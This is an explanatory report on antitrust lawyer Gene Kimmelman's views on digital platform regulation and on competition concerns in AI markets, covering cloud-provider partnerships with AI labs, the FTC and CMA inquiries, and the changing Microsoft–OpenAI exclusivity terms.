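# Gene Kimmelman on market concentration in AI: cloud, compute, data and foundation models

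## Who is Gene Kimmelman, and how did he see digital markets before generative AI?

Gene Kimmelman is an American antitrust lawyer and consumer advocate. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, forbids companies from fixing prices together, making mergers that may substantially lessen competition, or winning or keeping a monopoly by improper means. Kimmelman has spent most of his career on industries where competition is hard to establish, first telephones and cable television, then online platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, and more recently artificial intelligence. Before the boom in generative AI, he already argued that lawsuits alone cannot make digital markets competitive and that Congress should set up a specialised regulator to work beside the courts. Some other critics of the big technology companies did not share this view.

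### From cable television to Yale and Harvard

Kimmelman earned his law degree from the University of Virginia in 1981 and then worked for consumer groups, first Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded, and then the Consumer Federation of America, where he helped shape the Cable Act of 1992. He was staff director and chief counsel of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee in the early 1990s and then led policy work at Consumer Reports for 14 years, according to FAS's short biography, *Gene Kimmelman*. During those years he also worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In both laws Congress used regulation to help rivals enter markets that cable and telephone companies controlled, and his later proposals for the internet draw a good deal on that experience.

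In 2009, under President Obama, he joined the Justice Department's Antitrust Division as chief counsel for competition policy. The division opposed AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile USA, allowed Comcast to buy NBCUniversal, and sued Apple and several publishers over the price of e-books. He left in 2012, and from 2014 he ran Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on technology and telecommunications policy.

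Kimmelman returned to the Justice Department in January 2021, in what Public Knowledge announced as a limited term as Senior Counselor to the Associate Attorney General. A speaker's biography from the European Conference, *Gene Kimmelman* (2023), gives his title as Deputy Associate Attorney General and his period of service as the first 18 months of the Biden administration, or until about mid-2022. *Testimony of Gene Kimmelman* (Kimmelman, 2025), written for a Senate hearing that October, lists him as a senior fellow at Yale's Tobin Economic Policy Center and at the Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government at Harvard Kennedy School. He already had a connection to Harvard before his job under Biden, as a 2020–21 fellow in the Shorenstein Center's *Digital Platforms & Democracy* programme. Some online biographies still place him at the Justice Department or Public Knowledge.

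### Market power and the AI supply chain

A firm has market power when it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing enough customers to make the move unprofitable. In AI, the question of market power arises at several stages of production. Chip companies supply specialised processors. Cloud providers, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest in the West, fill data centres with those chips and rent out the processing power, which engineers call "compute". Developers use compute and very large, broad collections of data to train foundation models, which are large models that can serve as the base for many products. The same companies or others then build applications such as chatbots and coding assistants.

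A firm that operates at more than one of these stages is vertically integrated. Google, for example, rents out computing and also trains its own foundation models. Integration can lower costs, but it also makes vertical foreclosure possible, in which the firm denies rivals an input or a route to customers, or gives them worse terms than it gives itself. One common route to customers is the default, the product that a phone or browser uses unless the user changes the setting.

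### Why large platforms stay large

Kimmelman made his general argument in *Only Regulation Can Jumpstart Competition in Big Tech*, a July 2019 commentary for Fortune written with Charlotte Slaiman, a colleague at Public Knowledge. Kimmelman and Slaiman (2019) attributed the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon to the ordinary economics of their markets.

Software has economies of scale. It costs a lot to write but almost nothing to supply to one more user, so the cost per user falls as the number of users grows. If a hypothetical service costs $100 million to build, a company with one million users must recover $100 from each, while a company with 100 million users must recover $1. Digital services can also have network effects, which make a service more valuable to each customer as more people use it. A social network is worth more to a person whose friends already use it, so a newcomer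 with a better product may still be a worse choice for anyone who would be joining without their friends.

Economists call the advantage from data an economy of scope, because separate pieces of information are worth more together. Kimmelman and Slaiman gave the example of a traveller who uses Google for both email and maps. Google can see the flight in the inbox and the traffic on the road, so it can tell the traveller when to leave. A rival map company without access to the email doesn't know about the flight. They counted habit as another advantage, since few people try Bing every few months to see whether it has caught up with Google.

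None of this is illegal, and an antitrust court can act only against a violation. It can stop the violation and sometimes try to restore the competition that was blocked, but it usually cannot go on to redesign the market, because judges would regard such an order as too broad. Kimmelman and Slaiman therefore wanted Congress to create a regulator that could require dominant platforms to work with competing services, forbid them to favour their own products, ban certain take-it-or-leave-it contract terms over customer data, and block some mergers too small or too uncertain for antitrust law to catch.

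The commentary doesn't measure how much of the concentration the economics alone explain, and the answer is open to dispute. Facebook overtook Myspace after 2004 even though Myspace initially had the larger network. Acquisitions also matter, and a British government panel led by the economist Jason Furman found in 2019 that the five largest technology firms had made more than 400 in ten years and that competition authorities had blocked none of them. If much of the concentration came from mergers that enforcers allowed, stricter enforcement could do more than Kimmelman and Slaiman suggested.

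### The Digital Platform Agency

In August 2020 Kimmelman developed the idea into a detailed plan with Tom Wheeler and Phil Verveer. Wheeler had chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, and Verveer had been the government's first lead counsel in the case that broke up AT&T. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020) called for a Digital Platform Agency. Axios, in *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020), presented the plan alongside two other options then under discussion: rewriting the antitrust laws, and taking a chance on lawsuits under the existing ones.

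Their simplest complaint about the courts was that cases took too long. A government case against American Express began in October 2010 and ended in the Supreme Court in June 2018. The AT&T case took more than nine years from complaint to breakup. Government scrutiny of Microsoft lasted, by the longest count, from 1990 to 2004. Google's Chrome later displaced both Microsoft's browser and the rivals that the case might have helped.

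The law is also narrow. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 allows a company to hold a monopoly, so prosecutors must show that it gained or kept the monopoly by improper means rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. Wheeler and colleagues thought that a majority of the Supreme Court still followed the Chicago School, whose adherents believe that market power usually doesn't last and that punishing an innocent firm does more damage than sparing a guilty one.

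If a judge orders a platform to deal with its rivals, someone must set the price, quality and technical terms, and keep revising them as the technology changes. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that such orders turn judges into central planners. Phillip Areeda, an influential scholarly critic of these orders, had conceded that they might be practical where a regulator already exists to control the terms. Wheeler and colleagues used that exception to argue that an agency could do the supervision that courts do badly, whether the duty to deal came from a judge or from the agency's own rules.

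The plan is a form of ex ante regulation, which sets rules in advance instead of relying on lawsuits after harm has occurred. Congress would base it on two old principles of common law, the law judges have built up case by case. Under the duty of care, a company must look for the harm its business may cause and reduce it, as railways had to guard against engine cinders setting fire to barns. Under the duty to deal, the operator of an essential service must serve everyone on equal terms, like a ferryman at a river crossing. This duty would apply only to platforms the agency found systemically important, for example because consumers relied on a single provider and other businesses could reach those consumers only through it.

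The agency could demand documents and testimony, issue injunctions and levy fines. People with a claim for damage could take it to either the agency or a federal court. The web version of the plan, Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman's *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (2020), specified three commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than two of them from one party.

Rules would normally come about in four steps:

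1. A company, a member of the public, a body called the Code Council or the agency itself raises a problem, and the commissioners vote to open a consultation.
2. The Code Council, half of whose members represent industry and half the public, has up to six months to collect evidence and recommend a code of conduct. Members who disagree may send a minority report.
3. The agency takes public comments for up to three months.
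4. The commissioners adopt, reject or amend the code line by line, by majority vote, and publish their reasons. Companies must then obey it.

The commissioners could also bypass the council and write a rule themselves, though they would normally have to spend at least six months on it. The authors hoped this threat would keep the companies cooperative. Nine months plus the commissioners' own deliberation, for which the plan sets no deadline, looks quick beside the eight years of the American Express case, but that count excludes litigation. The agency would work under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies challenge federal rules in court, and a large platform would probably do so.

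The authors cited Britain as a precedent. Its competition authority had ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other firms through common technical interfaces. About a year after those interfaces became widely usable, just under 200 outside firms had permission to take part and 70 were operating. That is decent evidence that such an order can bring in new firms, though the figures do not show whether customers got better or cheaper banking.

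AI is a minor topic in the plan. The plan uses the analyst Azeem Azhar's phrase "AI Lock-in Loop" for a cycle in which data improves AI, better AI improves products, and better products bring in more data. But it limits the agency to the consumer-facing activities of powerful digital companies. A chatbot would fit that description more easily than selling chips or renting computing to AI developers.

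### Interoperability before breakups

Antitrust lawyers distinguish structural remedies, which change what a firm owns, from conduct remedies, which change how it behaves. Wheeler and colleagues accepted the usual view that structural remedies are better, other things being equal, because they change a firm's incentives. They named YouTube, Instagram and parts of Google's advertising business among the candidates for sale if the government won its cases. But they worried that a breakup could make the remaining business less efficient, and cited the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who doubted that anyone could split a highly integrated platform without seriously harming consumers.

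Kimmelman put more weight on interoperability, the ability of competing services to connect and exchange data. This preference follows from his diagnosis. If a court separated Instagram from Facebook, each would keep its own network effects, and a small rival to either would still have to persuade users to leave their friends behind. If Facebook had to exchange messages with the rival, users could switch and stay in touch, and Facebook's size would protect it much less. Kimmelman and Slaiman wrote that such access could create competition against Facebook "with or without a breakup", so he did not rule breakups out. He has also said that harsher remedies can be justified but take some benefits away from consumers.

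Kimmelman took his models from the telephone industry. Connection between networks was central to the 1982 AT&T settlement, and American regulators later made switching mobile companies much easier by letting customers keep their numbers. Even the breakup of AT&T needed regulators, because state regulators had to block almost $20 billion in rate increases requested by the newly separate local telephone companies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *To Make the Tech Sector Competitive, Antitrust Is Only Half the Answer*, an essay from early 2019.

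Interoperability has its own difficulties, which Wheeler and colleagues discuss at length. Somebody must decide which data the platform shares, how often, in what detail and at what price, while protecting privacy. A dominant firm also has a strong incentive to make the connection work badly. These difficulties are much of the reason Wheeler and colleagues wanted a permanent agency with engineers on its staff.

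### The objections from reformers

The plan irritated reformers who wanted enforcers to break up the companies through antitrust suits. Many of them belonged to the New Brandeis movement, named after Justice Louis Brandeis, an early critic of corporate size. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, criticized the proposed agency. ProMarket's *What Should the Biden Administration's Antitrust Agenda Look Like?* (2020) introduced her as one of the movement's most prominent voices.

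In January 2021, Kimmelman was a candidate for a deputy's post in the Antitrust Division. The Intercept reported in *Big Tech Critics Alarmed at Direction of Biden Antitrust Personnel* (2021) that his support for a new agency had made some reformers doubt his commitment to aggressive enforcement. Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, criticized him over the e-books case, arguing that the Justice Department had sued publishers for defending themselves when it should have sued Amazon. Teachout objected to Obama-era officials as a group because people tend to believe their earlier decisions were right. The Intercept also noted that Public Knowledge took a modest amount of money from Google, but said that people normally describe Kimmelman as a critic of the large technology companies.

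Reformers feared that a new agency would muddle antitrust cases that were already clear. Wheeler and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They wanted the ongoing investigations to finish as fast as possible, and they wrote that the new statute must not displace the antitrust laws, even by implication. The fear was still reasonable, because Congress had put a similar safeguard into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, yet in *Trinko* the Supreme Court treated the existence of a telecommunications regulator as a reason for antitrust courts to hold back.

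The reformers also feared capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Reserving half the council's seats for industry invites that suspicion. The authors' answer was that the council could only make recommendations, which the commissioners could overrule, and that the commissioners could also act alone. This limits the harm a captured council could do, but it does little if the commissioners themselves are captured. One of the authors' own precedents gives some grounds for worry. Brokerage firms in the United States answer to an industry body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office found that the level of the commission's supervision had varied and told it to do better.

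## What has Kimmelman said since 2022 about market power in AI?

Kimmelman has said little in public specifically about market power in AI. Since leaving the Justice Department, where he oversaw the Antitrust Division according to Harvard Kennedy School, he has mostly discussed search engines and Europe's new rules for large platforms. AI appears in two short passages of a 2024 article about Google, which he wrote with seven other scholars, and was one topic of a Harvard seminar in February 2026. Any fuller account of his views on AI has to rely on analogy with search, and the analogy is much stronger for some AI markets than for others.

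### The Harvard seminar of February 2026

On 3 February 2026, Kimmelman joined a panel at Harvard Kennedy School on whether the monopoly cases against Google and Meta had delivered "tangible market benefits", and what else competition and innovation need in a world increasingly driven by generative AI. The panel followed two setbacks for supporters of antitrust suits. In the autumn of 2025, one judge declined to break up Google and another rejected the government's case against Meta (Technology Policy Institute, *After Google and Meta*, 2026).

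Harvard Kennedy School (2026) listed Kimmelman as one of seven panelists. The others were Jason Furman, who had led the British review of digital competition; Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT; Tom Wheeler, Kimmelman's co-author on the 2020 plan for a platform agency; Jonathan Sallet, a former general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission; Mike Walker of the consultancy Frontier Economics; and John Haigh, who co-directs the Harvard centre that held the event.

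Harvard's catalogue entry for the video, *Has Antitrust Enforcement Tamed the Tech Giants?* (Kimmelman, Rose and Wheeler, 2026), repeats the questions and the names but does not record who argued what, and there is no known transcript. The seminar shows that Kimmelman was taking part in the debate over competition and generative AI by early 2026, but the written record doesn't include his answer to either question.

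### Europe's rules and the advice to Big Tech

Kimmelman had earlier written about the balance between lawsuits and regulation with Ariel Ezrachi, a professor of competition law at Oxford. Their article, *The Challenges to (Re)forming a Platform Economy for the People*, appeared on 30 October 2020, ten days after the Justice Department sued Google over search. Ezrachi and Kimmelman (2020) argued for measured antitrust enforcement together with a broader system of regulation. They accepted that many markets correct themselves but thought enforcers had trusted digital markets to do so for too long. The article came two years before the boom in generative AI and applies to it only by analogy.

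After leaving government, Kimmelman discussed the Digital Markets Act, the European Union law that sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. Its nearly two dozen rules cover matters such as preinstalled apps, interoperability and users' ability to move their data. At Harvard in October 2022, he called such laws "a welcome pushback against the tendency to monopolize these key markets" (Goldston and Lourenco 2022, *Former DOJ Official Gene Kimmelman Talks Digital Market Regulation*, Harvard Crimson). He conceded that Americans usually like regulation less than Europeans do, but he expected them to come to support such laws because they like having a choice of products.

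He also expected the companies to follow the European rules elsewhere, because they "can't run two fundamentally different businesses". He was at least partly wrong. In March 2024 Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union but not in the United States. Companies can fairly easily vary their software by country, so a European rule about preset chatbots could also affect only European customers.

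Two weeks after the Harvard talk, Kimmelman made a longer argument in *Fighting New Antitrust Rules Is a Bad Move for Big Tech* (2022), written with Brooke Fox and the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton. They wrote that there was strong evidence that the main platform markets "cannot self-correct". They gave the same reasons he had given in 2019, chiefly network effects and the tiny cost of serving one more user.

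They were also pessimistic about ordinary enforcement of competition law. The article, which The Information published first and ProMarket reprinted, quotes the economist Cristina Caffarra on the European cases against large platforms. After losing a case, the company designs its own remedy. The regulator usually finds it inadequate and tells the company to start again. Throughout, the company knows far more about its business than the regulator does. Fines had risen over the years, but the markets had changed little.

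Fox and colleagues told Congress that it was "already a decade late" in regulating platforms. They advised the companies to help write the rules instead of resisting them, because they thought regulation was coming anyway. As evidence, they cited the 242 House members who had voted for a bill to strengthen merger enforcement, and a 2021 Gallup finding that 57% of Americans wanted politicians to do more to regulate technology firms. But that Congress ended without a vote on Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill, the main platform bill, which would have stopped dominant platforms from favouring their own products.

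One of their arguments is weak. Technology companies and their trade groups had spent at least $95 million since 2021 on lobbying against antitrust bills, and another $120 million on political advertisements. Fox and colleagues read this as a sign that the bills were needed. They borrowed a "screaming test" from the scholars Luigi Zingales and Filippo Lancieri, which holds that a rule that helps consumers must hurt the industry a bit, so loud opposition is a good sign. But companies would also lobby against a badly designed rule that hurt them. Their spending shows how much they expected to lose, but it is little evidence of whether consumers would have gained.

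The article appeared on 26 October 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and does not mention AI. Generative AI has since become the main reason to think platform markets may be able to correct themselves. When Judge Amit Mehta refused to break up Google in September 2025, he wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025).

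Kimmelman has also advised enforcers, as one of nine authors of *Enforcing the Digital Markets Act* (Cremer, Dinielli and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how the European Commission should apply the new law. The paper gives an important role to the compliance report, in which each large platform covered by the law explains how it is obeying the rules, and discusses how to make companies write useful reports. A good report would reduce the information gap that Caffarra had described. Kimmelman and his co-authors also recommended which cases the Commission should take first and how to combine the act with Article 102, the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position. They wanted the Commission to start planning an independent evaluation of the act at once.

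He returned to the subject in October 2025 with a talk on whether the act had been a success or a failure. Harvard Kennedy School's *European Competition Under the Digital Markets Act* (2025), which announced the talk, does not include his answer.

### How a default protects Google

*What We Learn About the Behavioral Economics of Defaults*, on the government's search case against Google, is the most detailed of his recent articles and the closest to AI. ProMarket published it after the autumn 2023 trial and before the court ruled against Google in August 2024. Kimmelman wrote it with seven co-authors, including Scott Morton, Jacques Crémer of the Toulouse School of Economics and Amelia Fletcher of the University of East Anglia, and the article does not separate his views from theirs. Scott Morton disclosed consulting for Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, on matters unrelated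 to search defaults. Fletcher disclosed work in other litigation against Google. Kimmelman disclosed only training sessions on competition policy, none of them for technology companies.

Google paid Apple, Samsung, browser makers and phone carriers to make its search engine the default. Google argued in its defence that anyone can change the setting, and that people stay because the product is better. The authors responded by citing Antonio Rangel, a Caltech professor who testified for the government. Before switching, people have to know that other search engines exist and that they can change the setting. They then have to work out which alternative they would prefer, although they may take the default as a recommendation. Finally, they have to find the right menu. Some people give up or never start, even if they would prefer another search engine.

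Defaults also affect quality, because a search engine improves as it learns from more queries. The authors expected this benefit to shrink as a search engine grows. If Google's share rises from 90% to 96%, it gets about 7% more data and its results hardly change. If Bing's share rises from 2% to 8%, it gets four times as much data and could improve a lot, which would attract more users and still more data. This feedback loop is plausible, but they admitted that nobody had measured how strong it is.

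Price is another obstacle for newcomers to search. In most markets, a newcomer can win customers by charging less than the established firm, but search is already free, and the authors thought it unrealistic for a search engine to pay people to use it. A rival to a free chatbot would face the same problem, though a newcomer in cloud computing or paid access to foundation models could offer a discount.

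The evidence for default effects is strong, although some of the comparisons probably exaggerate them. The best evidence is Google's payments to Apple, which exceeded $18 billion a year. That was apparently 36% of the search advertising revenue earned on Apple devices, which implies total revenue of about $50 billion. Google would hardly have paid so much for a setting that made no difference. Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who also testified for the government, estimated that Google would lose as much as 33% of all queries if its rivals held the default position.

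The differences between browsers look even larger. Bing had less than 5% of searches on Chrome, Firefox and Safari, where Google was the default, but nearly 80% on Microsoft's Edge, where Bing was the default. However, people who strongly prefer Google may well install Chrome, which leaves Edge with users who don't mind Bing. Russia offers a better test, and Google's share there fell from over 60% to around 40% after phones began asking users to choose a search engine. But Russia has a strong local search engine, Yandex, and most countries have no comparable one.

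The authors did not want to get rid of defaults, since nobody wants to choose a search engine every time they open a browser. They asked how the market would have looked without Google's restrictions. Some people might have picked a service with more privacy or fewer advertisements, and rivals with more users would have had more data to improve their services. New products might also have appeared. Samsung had planned to work with the software company Branch on a tool that could search inside apps as well as on the web. According to internal documents, Samsung dropped the plan because of its contract with Google.

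The article gives generative AI as an example of a technology that could undermine Google's position. It says rivals could seize such an opportunity only if they could "attract customers", and later adds that a new search engine, "say AI-enhanced", should gain users faster if Google could no longer impose its own default. These two passages are the clearest written statements about generative AI under Kimmelman's name. They partly answer Judge Mehta's later argument, since a better technology may not correct the market if users never come across it.

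The success of ChatGPT counts against a strong version of that answer. OpenAI won hundreds of millions of users mainly through its own website and app, without first controlling the search box on phones. People will evidently seek out a product if it differs enough from what they already have. Defaults probably matter more when people are choosing between similar products, such as two search engines or, increasingly, two chatbots.

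### The remedies for search

The paper sets out four conduct remedies. The mildest would bar Google from requiring default or exclusive placement, so that phone and browser makers could choose themselves or ask their users. Google could still share revenue with them as long as it attached no such conditions. But Google would probably win many of the default positions anyway, because its product is popular and it can afford to pay the most.

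The court could go further and bar Google from competing for defaults at all. Some users would then end up with a search engine they like less, because people accept defaults whether or not they suit them. A compulsory choice screen would avoid this by asking people to pick a search engine when they first use a phone. But people can judge a search engine only by using it, so many would choose the name they know. The paper cited an analysis of two such screens, which found that rivals gained between two and seven percentage points, far less than the fall in Russia. The screen's wording and design make a large difference.

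The remaining conduct remedy is data sharing. Google would have to give rivals records of what people search for and which results they click, so the rivals could train their own systems. Google would lose none of its data, and its users would not get worse results. The authors thought this would help but not close the whole gap, because Google also uses other kinds of user data to improve its index of the web.

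The authors said the court should consider structural remedies if these measures looked too weak or too slow. Google's web index, the constantly updated catalogue of pages that a search engine looks through, is very expensive to copy, and every search engine could use the same one. They proposed moving it to an independent non-profit that would charge Google and its rivals for access. Google could avoid the separation by offering the index to everyone at a low regulated price. They also listed selling Android, Google's phone operating system, as a possible remedy. They thought structural remedies, perhaps with some of the conduct rules, might well work better than conduct rules alone.

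The article is somewhat more favorable to structural remedies than the 2020 plan, though it concerns a single company and Kimmelman wrote it with seven others. He still prefers a regulator. He and his co-authors wrote that conduct remedies need monitoring and adjustment over time, and that this work would "ideally be carried out under specific regulation", or under court orders where no such regulation exists.

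### From chips to AI partnerships

Kimmelman has made no known statement on market power in chips or cloud computing. The record may be incomplete, because he also submitted Senate testimony in October 2025 and may have signed joint letters on AI. His articles concern consumer services, and their arguments about habit and inattention apply poorly to a company that spends millions of dollars on computing and employs engineers to compare suppliers.

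Kimmelman has a clear position on search data, and part of it could extend to AI. Records of queries and clicks are different from the books, web pages and computer code that developers use to train foundation models, and he has no known view on who should have access to that training material. A shared web index would be more directly useful to AI companies, because chatbots have to find current pages to answer questions about recent events. But the 2024 proposal was for search engines and did not cover whether AI developers should be able to buy access.

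The 2024 article treats generative AI as a possible challenger to Google and does not address whether foundation models might have dominant firms of their own. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) took up that question in May 2026, describing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models. They wanted a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality against application developers who depend on those models and also compete with their makers. This closely resembles the duty to deal that Wheeler and Kimmelman proposed for platforms in 2020, but Kimmelman did not write the 2026 piece, and there is no sign that he has endorsed it.

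Kimmelman also has no known statement on partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs, such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The closest is his criticism of Google's contracts with phone and browser makers. If an AI company paid a phone maker to preset its chatbot and exclude others, the argument about defaults would apply almost unchanged, as would the proposed ban on exclusive terms. The remedies in the 2024 article don't address the other questions raised by an investment in a lab, such as whether the investor can influence the lab's decisions or require it to buy computing from the investor.

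## Could firms that control chips, cloud and data shut out rival AI developers?

American and British competition officials have investigated cloud providers' investments in AI labs. They found contract terms that could help a provider shut out rivals, but neither inquiry established whether any provider had done so. Microsoft and OpenAI, whose partnership attracted the most attention, have since dropped most of its exclusive terms.

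### How foreclosure works

A cloud provider could refuse to sell computing power to a developer whose model competes with its own. It could also block the developer's route to customers by keeping the model out of the online catalogue where the provider's business customers choose their AI. Milder forms of foreclosure include charging the developer more or making it wait longer for new chips.

In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider hosts a rival's AI model and earns $2 a month on each of the model's 1,000 users. It earns $5 a month on each user of its own model. Cutting the rival off would lose the provider $2,000 a month, so it would profit only if more than 400 of the rival's users switched to its own model. The rest may choose a third company's model or stop using AI.

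The plan will probably fail if the rival can move to another cloud. The provider still loses $2,000 a month, but most users stay with the rival. If 100 of them leave during the disruption and choose the provider's model, the provider earns $500 a month from them and is $1,500 a month worse off overall. But moving may be expensive, in which case the provider can charge the rival more without cutting it off. If the move would cost $12,000, a rival that plans a year ahead will accept a price increase of nearly $1,000 a month.

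Shutting out a rival AI developer costs a cloud provider much less when computing is scarce. If other customers are waiting, the provider can rent them the freed machines at the same profit, and it also gains from every user who switches from the rival's product to its own. The rival will also struggle to find another cloud, because the others are full too.

A provider that owns part of an AI developer has less reason to cut off a rival than one that owns all of it. Suppose the provider has no model of its own but earns $3 a month on each user of a partner's model, from computing and its share of the profits combined. At least 667 of the rival's 1,000 users would have to switch to the partner for the cutoff to be profitable.

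The Chicago School doubted that a monopolist would usually gain from such tactics. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, illustrates the reasoning with a company that has a monopoly on shoemaking machines. The company would gain nothing by also forcing shoemakers to buy its leather, because it could already take the whole monopoly profit through the price of the machines.

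Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, accepts that foreclosure can still do harm when it raises the cost of entry for competitors who are at least as efficient. The standard case is Microsoft's treatment of Netscape in the 1990s. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and used contracts to obstruct Netscape's main channels to users. The government argued that Netscape threatened Windows itself, so Microsoft had more to protect than its profit on browsers. A large technology company could have the same motive to hold back an AI developer that threatened its main business. That motive is not included in the example's monthly sums.

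### What the American inquiry found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust enforcer, ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Redactions in the report often hide which company a finding concerns.

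According to press reports and company announcements collected by the staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, which was more than Google had invested. OpenAI had also committed billions to Microsoft. One cloud provider noted internally that it risked little, because if its partner ran out of money it could resell the computing or use it itself. A provider that cut off a rival could do the same, so it would lose little money.

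Some contracts restricted whom the developers could work with. Microsoft was publicly known to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as the ones it sold directly. It could not launch a new model on its own service first, or draw customers away from the cloud with a substantially better one.

Switching clouds would also take a lot of work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. Nvidia's widely used programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

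Some cloud providers also saw the revenue, customer numbers and technical methods of partners whose models competed with their own. One regarded its partnership as temporary, until its own model could compete, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. This could reduce the lead that makes an independent developer a threat, though it isn't foreclosure, because nobody loses access to anything.

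The FTC staff had less evidence about developers outside the partnerships. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing but couldn't commit to long contracts. The chip shortage is enough to explain this without any plan to exclude the startups. The staff did not know whether the problem had continued.

A company could withhold data from rivals much as it could withhold computing power. The cloud providers' other businesses hold emails, messages and other private material that a rival cannot collect from the web, and at least one AI developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products. Rivals can still collect public pages, hire people to write material or buy licences. In a summary of the study, the FTC staff listed the effect of these data advantages on other developers as a question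 for future work, so there is little evidence here that data alone shuts anyone out.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report, but two dissented from its section on possible harms. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the staff had looked at only three partnerships and had finished within a year. The staff wrote that they had not analysed the effect on competition. Ferguson's objection is a fair criticism of the staff's predictions, but it does not weaken their account of the contracts, much of which came from the companies' own documents. He also wanted the commission to prevent large technology companies from using control of AI developers to blunt competition from them.

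### Why Britain did not review the partnership

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case in December 2023 to decide whether Microsoft had gained enough new control over OpenAI for their partnership to count as a merger. Shortly before, OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and the company had reinstated him four days later. During those four days, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him.

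British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over another company's commercial policy, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and a controlling interest. The CMA can review a move from a lower level to a higher one. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (5 March 2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and still had a high level of it, but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing.

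By then it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019. The CMA had not thought that deal worth investigating, because AI was then at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, officials again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft's influence had probably not changed. An investment that looks harmless at first can therefore grow more than tenfold without giving the CMA a new reason to review it.

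The CMA said its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. Its officials had worried that Microsoft might shut out rival cloud providers and makers of office software by restricting their access to OpenAI's models. They also considered the value of OpenAI's business to cloud providers, since rivals may find it harder to grow if they can't sell computing to one of the largest buyers.

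### How Microsoft's exclusivity has changed

Much of that concern depended on exclusive terms that the two companies have since relaxed in three steps. In the table, API stands for application programming interface, the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

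| Terms from | Where OpenAI could get computing | Where OpenAI could offer its products | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft only | Microsoft's cloud only | Exclusive, except for OpenAI's own use and AGI |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | API on Microsoft's cloud only | Exclusive, with the same exceptions |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, with no first refusal for Microsoft | API on Microsoft's cloud only until AGI, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Exclusive until AGI |
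| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Microsoft as the primary cloud partner | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Microsoft's | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |

Under the October terms, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026 the companies went further and allowed OpenAI to serve all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). This removed the contractual basis for most of the CMA's concern about rival clouds.

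Microsoft still has considerable influence. It remains a major shareholder, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment may keep much of its work on Microsoft's cloud even without an exclusivity clause. Launching first could also help Microsoft win customers, though Microsoft did not say how long its head start would last.

OpenAI has made a similar deal with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Having two large suppliers should help OpenAI bargain with each, but a smaller developer that cannot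 promise to spend $100 billion has much less to bargain with.

### The case that partnerships help competition

Barnett thinks the partnerships have mostly helped competition. He says they divide the work efficiently, with developers supplying expertise and large platforms supplying money and computers. Investors might not have risked billions of dollars on OpenAI before it had significant revenue, and without Microsoft it might still be a little-known startup. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly launched its chatbot in January 2025 on a budget of a few million dollars, but it had probably spent about $500 million, including development and infrastructure.

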